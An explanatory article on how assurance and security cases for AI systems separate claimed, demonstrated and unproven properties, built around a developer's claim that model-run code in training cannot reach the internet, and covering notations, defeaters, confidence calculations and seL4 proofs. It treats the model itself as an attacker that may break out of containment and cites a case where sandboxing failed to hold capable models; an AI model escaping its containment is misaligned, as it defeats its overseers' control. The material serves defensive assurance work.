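# How assurance cases for AI systems report security properties that are claimed, demonstrated or unproven

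## What an assurance case is, and the difference between a claim and its evidence

An assurance case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. Assurance cases for safety and security are called safety cases and security cases. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil write assurance cases before big decisions, such as whether to switch on a plant. The reader is usually a regulator, a board or a customer who did not build the system and cannot inspect all of it, so they have to work out from the document which claims are supported by evidence and which are only asserted.

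ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022) is the international standard for the structure of assurance cases. It defines an assurance case as something an auditor can examine that gives "a convincing and sound argument for a claim" from tangible evidence in a given context. "Sound" has the logician's meaning here. An argument is sound if it is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are, and its premises are in fact true. This is a demanding requirement, and a case can conform to the standard without meeting it, because the standard covers structure and terms and places no requirements on the quality of the contents.

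AI developers now face the same problem of showing that their claims are true. When a company trains a model by reinforcement learning (trial and error, with a reward for success), the model may write programs and run them on the company's machines, and the company wants those programs to stay there. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes training its most advanced models without live internet access as the responsible approach. Suppose a developer claims that no code run by a model in training can connect to the public internet.

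### The parts of a case

That sentence is the top-level claim, the one the developer ultimately wants the reader to accept. It is too big to check in one go, so the author breaks it into sub-claims:

1. The isolation software works, meaning that it blocks every kind of outbound connection in its specification.
2. Operators have configured it as designed on every machine where the model's code runs.
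3. No shared service that the code can reach, such as a store of software packages, offers a route to the internet.
4. Staff notice any breach within 30 minutes.
5. Staff can stop the run.

The argument is the reasoning that leads from the sub-claims to the top-level claim. The software, its configuration and the shared services all affect whether code can connect. Noticing a breach and stopping the run matter only after code has connected, so they don't support the claim as worded. Weinstock and Lipson (2013), in *Evidence of Assurance*, separate a system's resistance to attack from its recognition of trouble and its recovery afterwards. The imaginary developer needs a second top-level claim, that any breach would be short, with the last two sub-claims under it.

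OpenAI's August 2026 changes show the same division in a real programme. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) lists stronger isolation for untrusted code and the removal of shared services that might be vulnerable. Separately, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and it expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Any of these measures could work while another failed.

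The imaginary argument has a second gap. Even if the software, the configuration and the shared services are all in order, the conclusion follows only if the code has no other way out, so the case also needs an argument that the list of routes is complete. Authors do skip this kind of step. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise a published template for AI safety cases that puts evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument in between.

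Evidence is what the author offers to support a claim, such as a test report, a design document or a log. In the ISO/IEC/IEEE definition, an item of evidence has four parts: the artefact itself, the scope to which it applies, its uncertainty (how trustworthy the source is, how accurate the measurement) and its assumptions. For the sub-claim about configuration, the artefact might be a record of each machine's settings on 3 March. Its scope is those machines on that day. Its uncertainty includes the possibility that the checking tool misread a setting. Anyone who relies on the record on 10 March assumes that the settings have not changed since.

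The strength of evidence depends on the claim it is meant to support. Weinstock and Lipson borrow an example from criminal law. To show that John Doe was at the scene of a crime, a partial fingerprint from the scene that matches his with 85% probability is much stronger evidence than a full print from ten miles away that matches with 99% probability. Similarly, even a meticulous test of last year's computer cluster is weak evidence that the current cluster is secure.

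The rest of an assurance case consists of context and assumptions. Context defines the terms used in the claims. For example, the author must decide whether code that requests a stored copy of a web page from an internal server has connected to the public internet, and this choice may determine whether the claim is true. Assumptions are statements the case relies on without supporting them, for example that no member of staff helps the model.

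### Where the practice came from

The practice began in Britain. Feakins and colleagues date its formal introduction to 1965, in the nuclear industry, and industrial accidents did much to spread it. Barrell (1992), then head of the regulator's offshore safety division, recalled that a 1974 explosion at a chemical plant at Flixborough profoundly influenced how Britain regulated major hazards on land. In 1988 the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people on a North Sea oil platform. The inquiry that followed made 106 recommendations. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) quotes the first, which was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation. Security followed in the 2000s, when *Arguing Security* (Goodenough, Lipson and Weinstock, 2007) set out how to write a case for a security property. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues,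 2024) applied the idea to advanced AI in March 2024, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) worked out its components that October. The UK government's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme, and its *Safety Cases* page lists five publications between December 2024 and June 2025.

Researchers disagree about how well the safety case has carried over from older industries to AI. Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers have mostly used it to justify releasing a finished model, whereas older industries develop the case alongside the system, from first design to decommissioning. They also point out that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate. AI cases tend to mix them. For example, Clymer and colleagues would have a developer argue in a safety case that a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained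 model, won't leave the server. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little evidence that safety cases work, though practitioners mostly consider them effective.

The institutions that want these documents for AI are cautious about them. The AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI* said in 2024 that no one could yet write full cases for much more advanced models. In September 2026 OpenAI still called safety cases an "aspirational north star", a phrase that appears in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By November it listed them among the processes it had introduced.

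### Boundary, threat model and period of validity

As it stands, nobody could check the imaginary developer's claim, because it does not identify the machines, the attacker or the dates.

The system boundary defines everything the claim covers, including which machines. If the developer includes only the training machines, the claim can be true of them even though a shared service just outside the boundary has its own internet connection. Clymer and colleagues use a wide boundary. They analyse the "macrosystem", which includes the models, the ordinary software around them and the people who review flagged outputs. Weinstock and Lipson likewise count operators, procedures and outsourced services as part of the system.

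A threat model states the attackers, resources and routes of attack that the author claims the property holds against. In this example the attacker is the model itself. A barrier that stops a program from reaching the internet by accident may not stop a model that is good at breaking into computers and gets thousands of attempts. Weinstock and Lipson trace vulnerabilities to this kind of mistake, where designers get the environment wrong or assume limits that an adversary does not have. So the same barrier can be adequate for one model and inadequate for its successor. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models attack its containment (the technical limits on what a model and its code can reach or change). In August 2026, according to Help Net Security, OpenAI applied its strictest controls to cyber-related work and to Astra, a model that it thought might reach the critical level of hacking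 ability in its framework.

This is also why a security claim needs a period of validity. The simplest kind is an end date, as in the ISO/IEC/IEEE example of an authentication certificate that is valid until 31 December 2020. Clymer and colleagues tie each case to a "deployment window", which a developer can extend only through a new assessment. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case that expires when the model has changed too much. It includes a margin for a year of better prompting and supporting software and for a set amount of further training, and the developer must write a new case once the model exceeds that margin. This design seems better for a model in training, because the model is constantly changing.

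With these details filled in, the claim might read: *Between 1 March and 31 May, no code that model M runs on cluster C, or on the shared services in annex A, can open a connection to the public internet, provided that M has only the tools its training tasks require, no member of staff helps it, and M scores below a set level on a test of hacking skill.* This is clumsy and much weaker than the original, but somebody could gather evidence for or against it.

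### Isolated, tested, holding

Compare three shorter statements that a developer might publish: "we isolate the environment", "we tested the isolation" and "the isolation holds".

A developer who writes "we isolate the environment" is describing a measure, and the statement is true if the software is in place and switched on, even if it leaks. "We tested the isolation" reports an event and is true whatever the test found. Of the three statements, only "the isolation holds" is about the outcome and amounts to the top-level claim. Buhl and colleagues write that a safety case must ultimately be about outcomes ("the system is safe enough"), and that claims about the product (its design follows the standards) or the process (the developer tested it with the best techniques) are not a substitute.

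A developer can isolate an environment, test it conscientiously and still miss a leak. An untested environment may also be securely isolated, but nobody is in a position to know. OpenAI describes a measure when it writes that network perimeters cut its research cluster off from the internet, and an activity when it writes that it continuously red-teams the system (has testers try to break it). Both are worth knowing, but a reader who wants to know whether the isolation holds also needs to know what the testers tried and whether any attempt succeeded.

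Even a result that shows no failures needs a supporting argument. The AI Security Institute accepts a red team's failure to break a safeguard as evidence only if the author also gives reasons to think the team was capable and had an incentive to succeed. A record with no security incidents is even weaker evidence because, as Weinstock and Lipson point out, the system may be unable to detect attacks, or nobody may have attacked it during the period.

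### Claimed, demonstrated and unproven

A reader can sort the statements in a case under three labels. A statement is *claimed* if the author asks the reader to accept it. It is *demonstrated* if the evidence covers it as worded, under the conditions stated. A statement that the case asserts or needs is *unproven* if the author has only assumed it, has not tested it or has supported only part of it, or if experts still dispute it. Unproven statements include some that the author never wrote down, such as the assumption that the list of routes is complete.

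These labels are a reading aid and don't come from any standard. ISO/IEC/IEEE do name one kind of gap, the "undeveloped argument", which is a placeholder for an argument the author has yet to supply. A case with such a placeholder in its main part counts as incomplete. Some notations mark open points in other ways, and some authors record specific reasons for doubt, called "defeaters".

Suppose the imaginary developer hands over the following file.

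| Sub-claim | Evidence in the file | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| The isolation software blocks every kind of connection in its specification | A test of each kind, on the version in use | Demonstrated for that version |
| Every machine has the designed configuration | Settings from 900 of 1,000 machines, all correct | Unproven as worded; demonstrated for the 900 |
| No shared service offers a route to the internet | Design documents, no tests | Unproven |
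| Staff notice any breach within 30 minutes | Ten staged breaches, nine noticed in time | False as worded |
| Staff can stop the run | Two drills, both successful | Demonstrated under the conditions of the drills |

The claim about noticing breaches is false, and a hundred more successes would not make it true, because it contains the word "any". The developer has to improve the monitoring or claim less. The claim about shared services may well be true, and nothing in the file counts against it, but the developer hasn't shown it. The top-level claim is also unproven, because two of its sub-claims are, and a single recorded connection of the kind it rules out would show it to be false. Real events sometimes settle such questions. According to OpenAI, the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 showed that sandboxing (running code in a closed-off environment) is not enough by itself to contain highly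 capable models.

"Out of scope" means that the case makes no claim either way. The imaginary claim does not cover an employee who copies the model onto a disk, or anything the model does after release, so a reader can infer nothing about either. Declaring limits is legitimate. Buhl and colleagues want a case's author to list the uses it does not cover, but they add that the author may then have to explain how the developer will prevent them.

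An author can honestly move a gap out of scope only by narrowing the top-level claim to match. Our imaginary developer could remove the row on shared services by declaring them somebody else's responsibility, but that would make the table look better without making the cluster more secure. The developer would also have to change "cannot connect" to "cannot connect directly". By contrast, OpenAI's September 2026 training guidelines recommend red-teaming every service that a model could touch during training, The Indian Express reported.

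An unproven claim at first has much the same effect as a false one for whoever has to approve the training run. Buhl and colleagues assume that a system is unsafe until its developer argues convincingly otherwise, and Weinstock and Lipson quote a US National Research Council committee that regards software as "guilty until proven innocent". Under that rule, the missing test of the shared services and the failed monitoring drill both hold up approval. The developer may be able to close the first gap just by running the test, but the failed drill calls for a change to the system or to the claim.

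## How arguments and notations mark a claim as supported, assumed or open

A reader can check the five sub-claims in the imaginary developer's file against their evidence by hand, but checking five hundred this way would be impractical. People who write long cases therefore draw the argument as a diagram or store it in a structured file, and mark the claims that still lack support. Goal Structuring Notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence and the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel all allow this, but they differ in which gaps can be recorded. None has a mark for "demonstrated", so readers have to judge for themselves whether a claim has been demonstrated.

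### Goal Structuring Notation

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) publishes the current rules in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A rectangle contains a claim, called a goal. A circle, called a solution, refers to an item of evidence. A parallelogram contains a strategy, the reasoning that links a goal to its sub-goals. Arrows with solid heads run from each goal to whatever supports it.

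An author can show that support is missing in two ways. A hollow diamond under a goal means that the author has left that line of argument undeveloped, though an argument could still be added. An oval with the letter A contains an assumption, which the standard defines as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement", and the author asks the reader to accept it without an argument.

The standard's example of an assumption, placed beside a strategy of arguing hazard by hazard, is that all credible hazards have been identified. The imaginary developer assumed, without writing it down, that the list of routes to the internet is complete. Putting that assumption in an oval in the same place would let a reviewer see it. However, an assumption applies to the whole argument beneath it and the author need not repeat it lower down, so someone who opens a large diagram at page nine to look at one machine's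 settings may never see the oval on page one.

An arrow from a goal to a circle represents a claim that the evidence is enough to establish the goal, and it looks the same whether the test behind it was thorough or weak. SCSC acknowledges that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. To defend a particular arrow, an author can mark it with a small solid square, called an "assurance claim point", that refers the reader to a separate argument for having confidence in that step. That argument can list the remaining weaknesses and give reasons for tolerating them.

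The 2021 version also added symbols for disagreement. A dashed arrow with an open head marks a challenge, and a cross over a goal, a circle or an arrow means that a challenge has defeated it. In the developer's case, a reviewer could draw a circle for the staged breach that staff noticed too late, run a dashed arrow from it to the goal "Staff notice any breach within 30 minutes", and cross out the goal. If somebody else then defeated that challenge, for example by showing that the clock in the drill was wrong, the cross would be removed.

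A challenge has to point to the part of the diagram it disputes. The developer's design documents for the shared services may be genuine, but the step from "the design has no route to the internet" to "the running service has none" is weak. The dashed arrow therefore belongs on that link, not on the documents. SCSC warns that a misplaced challenge leaves its effect on the rest of the argument unclear.

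A dashed arrow can also mean different things in different organisations. In the standard's worked example, a challenge defeats its target as soon as somebody draws it, and the target stays defeated until somebody defeats the challenge. But the standard also lets organisations treat a challenge as only a doubt to discuss later. Authors may record every stage of the dispute or just the outcome, so a diagram without dashed arrows doesn't show whether anyone challenged the argument.

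### Side-claims, and a status for every claim

Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) has a regular place for the kind of statement the developer left out. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) summarise the version used in their own method, Assurance 2.0. Each step in an argument has a parent claim, one or more sub-claims and usually a side-claim, which states the conditions under which the sub-claims are enough to support the parent claim. For the cluster, the side-claim would be that the list of routes is complete. The developer has to support it like any other claim, perhaps with an inventory of every cable and wireless link, or mark it as an assumption.

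Aviation history suggests that side-claims deserve this attention. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. They trace the failures to an earlier step, checking that the requirements dealt with all the hazards. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, nobody had properly dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single sensor. If AI containment is similar, a dangerous gap is more likely to come from overlooking a route than from testing one badly.

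The Object Management Group (OMG), a software standards body, takes a different approach and gives every claim a status. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026), or SACM, defines the parts of a case so that suppliers, customers and regulators can exchange it between software tools. Version 2.3, from October 2023, is the formal one, and version 2.4 was in beta in September 2026. A claim can have one of six values:

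- *asserted*: the author puts the claim forward, and readers can expect a supporting argument
- *needsSupport*: the author declares that the claim requires more evidence or argument
- *assumed*: the author deliberately offers no support
- *axiomatic*: the author declares the claim true as an axiom
- *defeated*: counter-evidence or a counter-argument has defeated the claim
- *asCited*: the claim cites another claim, which supports it

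OMG specifies *asserted* as the default value, but this status doesn't show that a claim is supported. OMG notes that an asserted claim may belong to an incomplete structure, in which the supporting argument is still missing. The developer's well-tested isolation software and its untested shared services could therefore both have the status *asserted*. A regulator who searched the file for *needsSupport* would find neither, because the search returns only claims that the author has marked as needing support.

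The table shows the marks beside the three labels from the running example. In GSN, an "away goal" refers to a goal in another part of the case.

| What the author records | GSN | CAE in Assurance 2.0 | SACM | How to read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A statement with an argument beneath it | Goal with arrows to sub-goals or evidence | Claim with sub-claims, side-claim and evidence | asserted | Claimed; demonstrated only if the evidence covers the wording |
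| A statement that needs more support | Hollow diamond | Unfinished branch | needsSupport | Claimed and unproven |
| A statement the case relies on without support | Oval with an A | Claim marked as an assumption | assumed | Unproven |
| A statement declared true from the outset | No separate symbol | Claim marked as an assumption | axiomatic | Unproven, unless it is true by definition |
| A statement that rests on a claim elsewhere | Away goal | Reference to a completed sub-case | asCited | Same as the cited claim |
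| A doubt still under discussion | Dashed arrow | Defeater | No separate value | Unproven for now |
| A successful challenge | Cross | Defeater that stands | defeated | Unproven, or false if the counter-evidence contradicts the claim itself |
| A doubt that somebody has accepted | Separate argument that the weakness is tolerable | Residual risk | No separate value | Unproven |

The word "defeated" is used both when a claim is shown to be false and when it loses its support. The late response in the breach drill shows that the claim about noticing any breach is false. An objection to the design documents would only remove the support for the claim about shared services, and that claim might still be true.

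### Assurance 2.0: from valid logic to defeaters

A notation records what the author thinks of each claim, and Assurance 2.0 is a method for deciding whether the author is right. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) aim for "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no credible new information would change the judgement. They assess it from four perspectives: logical soundness, probability, challenge by critics, and remaining risks.

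The assessor first checks the argument's logic. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) treats the argument as an approximation to a deductively valid proof, so at each step the sub-claims and the side-claim together should guarantee the parent claim. If they make the parent claim only likely, the case's author has to flag the step as inductive and take special care over it. For example, the developer's configuration record shows correct settings on 900 machines, which does not guarantee correct settings on all 1,000. The case's author can flag the step, claim less, or check the other 100 machines, which would probably take a morning.

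The argument must also be complete, meaning that every branch ends in evidence, an assumption, a residual risk or a reference to a completed sub-case. An author can complete a case by turning a hollow diamond, which marks an undeveloped claim, into an assumption, but this adds no knowledge about whether the claim is true. Partly for this reason, the method assesses more than the argument's logic.

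The next step is to search for defeaters. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) points out that a traditional case consists of a positive argument. People who spend months building one tend to notice what supports it. In Assurance 2.0, each defeater has its own small argument for or against it.

An *exact* defeater is the negation of what it challenges. For the claim that all 1,000 machines have the designed configuration, the exact defeater is "At least one machine does not have the designed configuration." If the developer refutes it by checking every machine, the claim follows. An *exploratory* defeater raises a doubt, such as "The checking tool may misread a setting." Refuting it removes that doubt but does not by itself prove that the settings are right. The author must eventually refute each exploratory defeater or accept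 it as a residual risk. Refuted ones may stay in the file as commentary.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to an argument that an AI system cannot help with cyberattacks. It recommends that people outside the company help look for flaws in the argument, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. Unlike an ordinary red team, which attacks the system, these "safety-case red-teamers" attack the written argument, so they can find a missing side-claim without testing the system.

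A vigorous search produces more doubts than a team can resolve at once. Barrett and colleagues would rank them by how much each doubt could lower confidence in the top-level claim, whether it could break the logic, how likely it is to be right, and how much work it would take to resolve. On this basis, the developer should test the shared services early, because a single route through any of them would make the top-level claim false and the tests take fairly little work.

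### Weighing a clean red-team result

Where an argument cites evidence, Assurance 2.0 separates a *measured* claim, about what the evidence is, from a *useful* claim, about what it means. For example, "The red team tried for two weeks and opened no connection" is a measured claim, offered in support of the useful claim "The boundary holds." The measured claim can be beyond dispute and still give little support to the useful one.

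To judge how much support it gives, Bloomfield and Rushby borrow measures from confirmation theory, the branch of philosophy that studies how evidence supports hypotheses. One of them, which they credit to Good, is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

log [ P(E|C) / P(E|¬C) ]

Here C is the useful claim and E is the evidence. P(E|C) is the probability of getting this evidence if the claim is true, and P(E|¬C) is the probability if the claim is false. When the two are equal, their ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the evidence doesn't help decide whether the claim is true, even if it was expensive to collect.

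Suppose an engineer thinks, before any red-teaming, that the boundary has a 0.7 chance of holding. If it does hold, the red team has a 0.99 chance of returning a clean result and a 0.01 chance of raising a false alarm. How confident the engineer should be after a clean result then depends on how often the team would return one when the boundary has a flaw.

Take a weak team first, one that misses the flaw with probability 0.6. The likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.6 = 1.65, and Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the boundary holds after a clean result:

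(0.7 × 0.99) / (0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.693 / 0.873 ≈ 0.79

A strong team misses the flaw with probability 0.1. Its ratio is 0.99/0.1 = 9.9, and the result is:

(0.7 × 0.99) / (0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.693 / 0.723 ≈ 0.96

Both teams can truthfully report "we found no way out". The weak team's result raises the engineer's confidence in the claim from 0.70 to only 0.79, which hardly justifies two weeks of work, while the strong team's result raises it to about 0.96. The AI Security Institute's request that authors show a red team was capable is in effect a request for evidence about P(E|¬C), the probability that the team would find no way out even if the claim were false.

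The developer could get some of that evidence by planting known flaws in a copy of the cluster and counting how many the team misses. It would be a rough estimate, because real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones. (How many attempts a test needs before its result bounds the failure rate is a separate, statistical question.)

Repeating the test with weak teams adds evidence slowly. It takes five independent clean results from weak teams to outweigh one from a strong team, since five factors of 1.65 multiply to about 12 and four to only about 7. If the same team repeats the test with the same tools, it will probably miss the same flaw, so its second report adds very little.

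Readers who start with different probabilities will also end with different ones. A sceptic who initially gives the boundary a 0.3 chance ends up at 0.41 after the weak team's clean result and 0.81 after the strong team's. The likelihood ratios are the same for every reader, so they are better to record in the file. The alternative measure in the same summary, credited to Keynes, is log [ P(C|E) / P(C) ], which depends on the starting probability. For someone already 95% sure, no evidence could score high on this measure, because their probability can rise by at most 5 percentage points.

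A positive finding is far more informative. The engineer's confidence drops from 0.7 to about 0.06 if the weak team reports a connection, and to about 0.03 if the strong team does. The remaining confidence reflects the chance of a false alarm, which the developer can usually settle by looking at the reported connection.

### Accepting the doubts that remain

Some doubts remain after these steps. Under Assurance 2.0, the assessor considers how many there are and how much risk each poses, and the developer must eliminate all but the negligible ones, which go into the case as residual risks. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) says the writer of a case has completed it only when someone has accepted any unresolved defeaters. A "sentencing statement" may then give the reasons for the decision to deploy.

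SCSC gives a small example of how to argue that a doubt is tolerable. The case for a hypothetical insulin pump relies on design documents written in a commercial word processor, and a fault in the word processor might have corrupted them. SCSC gives two reasons for tolerating this doubt. No one has reported such faults from the field, and the case is not very sensitive to them because engineers will test the pump as built, which should reveal an error in the documents.

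The same two questions work quite well for sorting the imaginary developer's doubts. One doubt is that the configuration tool may misread settings. If a second tool, written by other people, gives the same readings, there is no sign of trouble, and if an independent connection test would expose any wrong setting, the case is not very sensitive to the doubt. It could then reasonably be accepted. The doubt about the shared services should stay open, because nobody has looked for trouble there and the whole case depends on the answer.

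A director who accepts an unproven claim is making a decision about risk. The director may have good reasons to sign, but signing adds no evidence, so the claim remains unproven.

### Can a number express confidence in the whole case?

Researchers have argued for years about whether it is meaningful to put a probability on every claim and calculate one for the top-level claim. A director could compare the result, say 0.93, with a threshold of 0.95 and send the case back.

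Graydon and Holloway (2017) made the best-known objections to quantifying confidence. They examined proposed techniques and constructed counterexamples in which the calculation gives an implausible answer. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) cites them for the warning that people can manipulate confidence measures to create an illusion of rigour.

Averaging the probabilities of sub-claims can overstate confidence in the top-level claim. Suppose the top-level claim is true only if all five of its sub-claims are true. Four have a probability of 0.99 and the fifth has a probability of 0.10. The average is 0.81, but the top-level claim cannot be more probable than its least probable sub-claim, so its probability is at most 0.10. A developer could therefore get a high score from this method by hiding one improbable sub-claim among many probable ones.

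Counting doubts has the same problem. Goodenough and colleagues proposed a score written x|y, where y is the number of defeaters (doubts) in the argument and x is the number resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* notes that the method does not define how much confidence rises when x does. With a score of 9|10, the one open doubt could be about a typing error or about the shared services. Whoever writes the assurance case can also raise the score by adding doubts that are easy to resolve.

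A different difficulty arises with long arguments. Barrett and colleagues calculated that, to be 95% sure of the conclusion of a safety case fragment with seven components, an assessor would have to be about 99.3% sure of each component. They used two methods from Assurance 2.0, and both gave about the same figure.

The "sum of doubts" method adds up the doubt in each component. Seven doubts of 0.7 percentage points total 4.9, which leaves 95.1% confidence in the conclusion. This is a cautious figure that holds even if the components depend on one another. The "product" method assumes that the components are independent and multiplies their probabilities, so seven components at 99.3% each also give about 95%. If confidence in each component were 95%, confidence in the conclusion would be only 65% by the first method and 70% by the second. Seven is also a very small number of components. With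 seventy at 99.3% each, the figures would be 51% and 61%.

Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can reach 99.3% on claims that involve predictions, such as what attackers will manage to do with a model. They still found that working out the numbers can improve the case. They also warn that their result applies only to arguments in which every component must be true. When a claim has two different arguments, one can still support it if the other fails. If each had a 10% chance of failing and the failures were independent, both would fail only 1% of the time. But failures are often not independent, for example when both arguments rely on the same network map. Bloomfield and Rushby, in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, have since proposed a method that accounts for how independent and diverse the sub-claims are.

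For the input numbers, Barrett and colleagues suggest a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates over several rounds, with language models in place of the experts. They value it for being reproducible and potentially more transparent than human judgement. A regulator could rerun the procedure, but five models trained on much the same text could agree on a wrong answer every time.

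Few practitioners have adopted Assurance 2.0. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites a study of 19 practitioners in which at most two named it as a way of gaining confidence. The same was true of Bayesian networks and Dempster-Shafer theory, two established mathematical techniques.

The two sides are closer than this suggests. Bloomfield and Rushby call the ways of putting an overall probability on a case "fairly weak", and they think the main value lies in matching the amount of assurance work to the risk. That seems about right. A developer can use a calculation to find that the shared services matter more than the last hundred machines. This conclusion holds even if all the inputs are somewhat wrong, but those errors would make a pass mark of 0.95 unreliable.

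If a decision needs a probability, Barrett and colleagues, again following Bloomfield and Rushby, report that it is better to put it inside the claim. For example, "The chance of a connection during the run is below 1%" describes the cluster, and the author has to produce evidence for the 1%. This is much easier to check than "We are 99% confident that no code can connect", which describes confidence in the argument. The first claim is weaker than saying that no code can connect, but the evidence might be enough to support it.

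### Recording an open doubt

Doubts about an assurance case, called defeaters, can easily be lost when the person who raised them changes jobs or the system moves to a new version, because the diagram shows only a dashed arrow and a few words. In June 2026, Gohar and colleagues published a standard form for recording the reasoning behind a defeater. They based its 16 criteria on 46 papers about assurance cases, AI audits and design records. The criteria cover where the doubt came from, who examined it, why it matters, how far any remedy goes, and what people said for and against it.

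The resulting card covers the what, why, who, when, where and how of a doubt, and gives it a status such as open, mitigated or residual. The one-word status is a poor summary. For example, one card about a molecular circuit whose timing drifted in the laboratory has the status "mitigated". But according to the card's entry on residual risks, the circuit is still sensitive to temperature and to ageing chemicals. A reader who searched only for open doubts would miss this.

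There is little evidence yet that the cards help. Gohar and colleagues filled in two in detail, one for the molecular circuit and one for a drone that has to avoid other aircraft, and put twelve more in a public collection. They have not yet studied how other people use the cards. They expect some "defeater hacking", where a team records many minor doubts and leaves out the serious ones. The cards can't prevent this, although outside reviewers might.

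The hypothetical card below is for the developer's shared services. It condenses the published template and adds an owner, the person who must resolve the doubt. The template covers the expertise of the people who examined the doubt but has no separate field for an owner, and a doubt without an owner tends to stay open.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity and status | SERVICES-04, version 1, 16 February. Open. |
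| Claim in doubt | No shared service in annex A offers a route to the public internet. |
| Doubt | The only evidence is a set of design documents. A running service may differ from its design. |
| Source | Review of the written case by a network engineer from another team. |
| Rationale | One service with a route would make the top-level claim false, even if the isolation software works perfectly. |
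| Assumption behind the doubt | Staff can change a service without updating its design document. |
| Severity | High. Likelihood unknown, because nobody has tested the services. |
| Owner | Head of infrastructure security, who must report by 26 February. |
| Interim measure | Switch off every service that the training tasks do not need. Log outgoing traffic from the others. |
| Limits of the measure | A log records a connection but does not prevent one. |
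| Residual risk | A service still in use may have a route. Nobody has accepted this risk. |
| Trigger for review | Test results arrive; staff change or add a service; the log shows an outgoing connection; model M exceeds the hacking score in the top-level claim. |

The last row matters most after approval. Suppose the tests find nothing and the owner changes the status to "mitigated". In April an engineer adds a new package store to annex A. The doubt reopens because the February tests did not cover that store, and the card lists whom the engineer should call. If the research director instead decides in February not to wait for the tests, the status becomes "residual", the director's name goes on the card, and the claim about shared services stays unproven.

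## Formal proof: the property proved and the assumptions left outside it

A formal proof is a mathematical argument that a program meets a written specification. It can cover every possible input, while testing covers only what the testers tried. In a machine-checked proof, a program called a proof checker confirms each step.

The result always has the same form:

*If assumptions A₁, …, Aₙ hold, then M satisfies S.*

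A formal proof shows that, under stated assumptions, a mathematical description of a program meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program may do. The description is called a formal model and has nothing to do with AI models. A proof checker can confirm that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions hold for a particular machine, that the formal model matches that machine, or that the specification is what the customer needed. An assurance case that cites a proof has to support those last three points with other evidence.

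### What the seL4 proofs cover

seL4 is a kernel, the part of an operating system that controls the hardware directly and keeps other programs apart, so a fault in it can undo every other protection. The seL4 project has machine-checked proofs for roughly 10,000 lines of code, and it reports them unusually well by publishing what they cover.

The basic proof is of *functional correctness*: the kernel's source code, in the language C, does what the specification allows and nothing else. A compiler then translates the source code into binary, the instructions that the processor runs, and it could introduce faults of its own. For some versions of the kernel, a further proof rules this out. Together the two proofs form a chain:

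behaviours of the binary ⊆ behaviours of the C code ⊆ behaviours the specification allows

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. So if the specification never allows a program to write to another program's memory without permission, the binary never does either.

The security proofs establish three properties. *Integrity* means that a program cannot change data without authorisation, and *availability* means that it cannot interfere with other programs' access to resources. *Confidentiality* means that it cannot learn information from other programs without authorisation. Roughly, if program A has no authorised way to send anything to program B, then two runs of the system that start out looking identical to B, and differ only in A's secrets, must continue to look identical to B.

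The words "without authorisation" matter because whoever sets up the system grants the authorisations. If an engineer gives two programs write access to each other's memory, the theorem is still true but the programs are not isolated.

Many copies of seL4 have no proof, or only some of the proofs. seL4's *Verified Configurations* gives the properties proved for each combination of processor, board and settings. Four of them are:

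| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit ARM, Sabre Lite board | Proved | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| 64-bit ARM, Jetson TX2 board | Proved | In progress | In progress | Not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V, HiFive board | Proved | Proved | Proved | Not listed |
| 64-bit x86 | Proved | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

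Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that someone who downloads seL4 does not necessarily have a verified kernel. Building a system on a verified kernel also does not make the whole system verified.

### What the proofs assume

The project also publishes its assumptions, in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The main ones are:

- The hand-written assembly code, about 340 lines on ARM processors, is correct.
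- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches (small, fast memories) correctly.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right initial state.
- Devices that access memory directly, without going through the processor, are absent or do not misbehave.
- For confidentiality only, the formal model includes every channel through which information can flow.

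A reviewer can use this list, because 1,200 lines of start-up code can feasibly be read by hand. The project says its engineers have thoroughly reviewed the low-level parts. It also admits that the proof is weaker on how the kernel itself uses virtual memory, the mechanism that gives each program its own view of memory. The team worked out by hand which conditions it needed to prove there, and the project says readers "have to trust us" that the set is complete.

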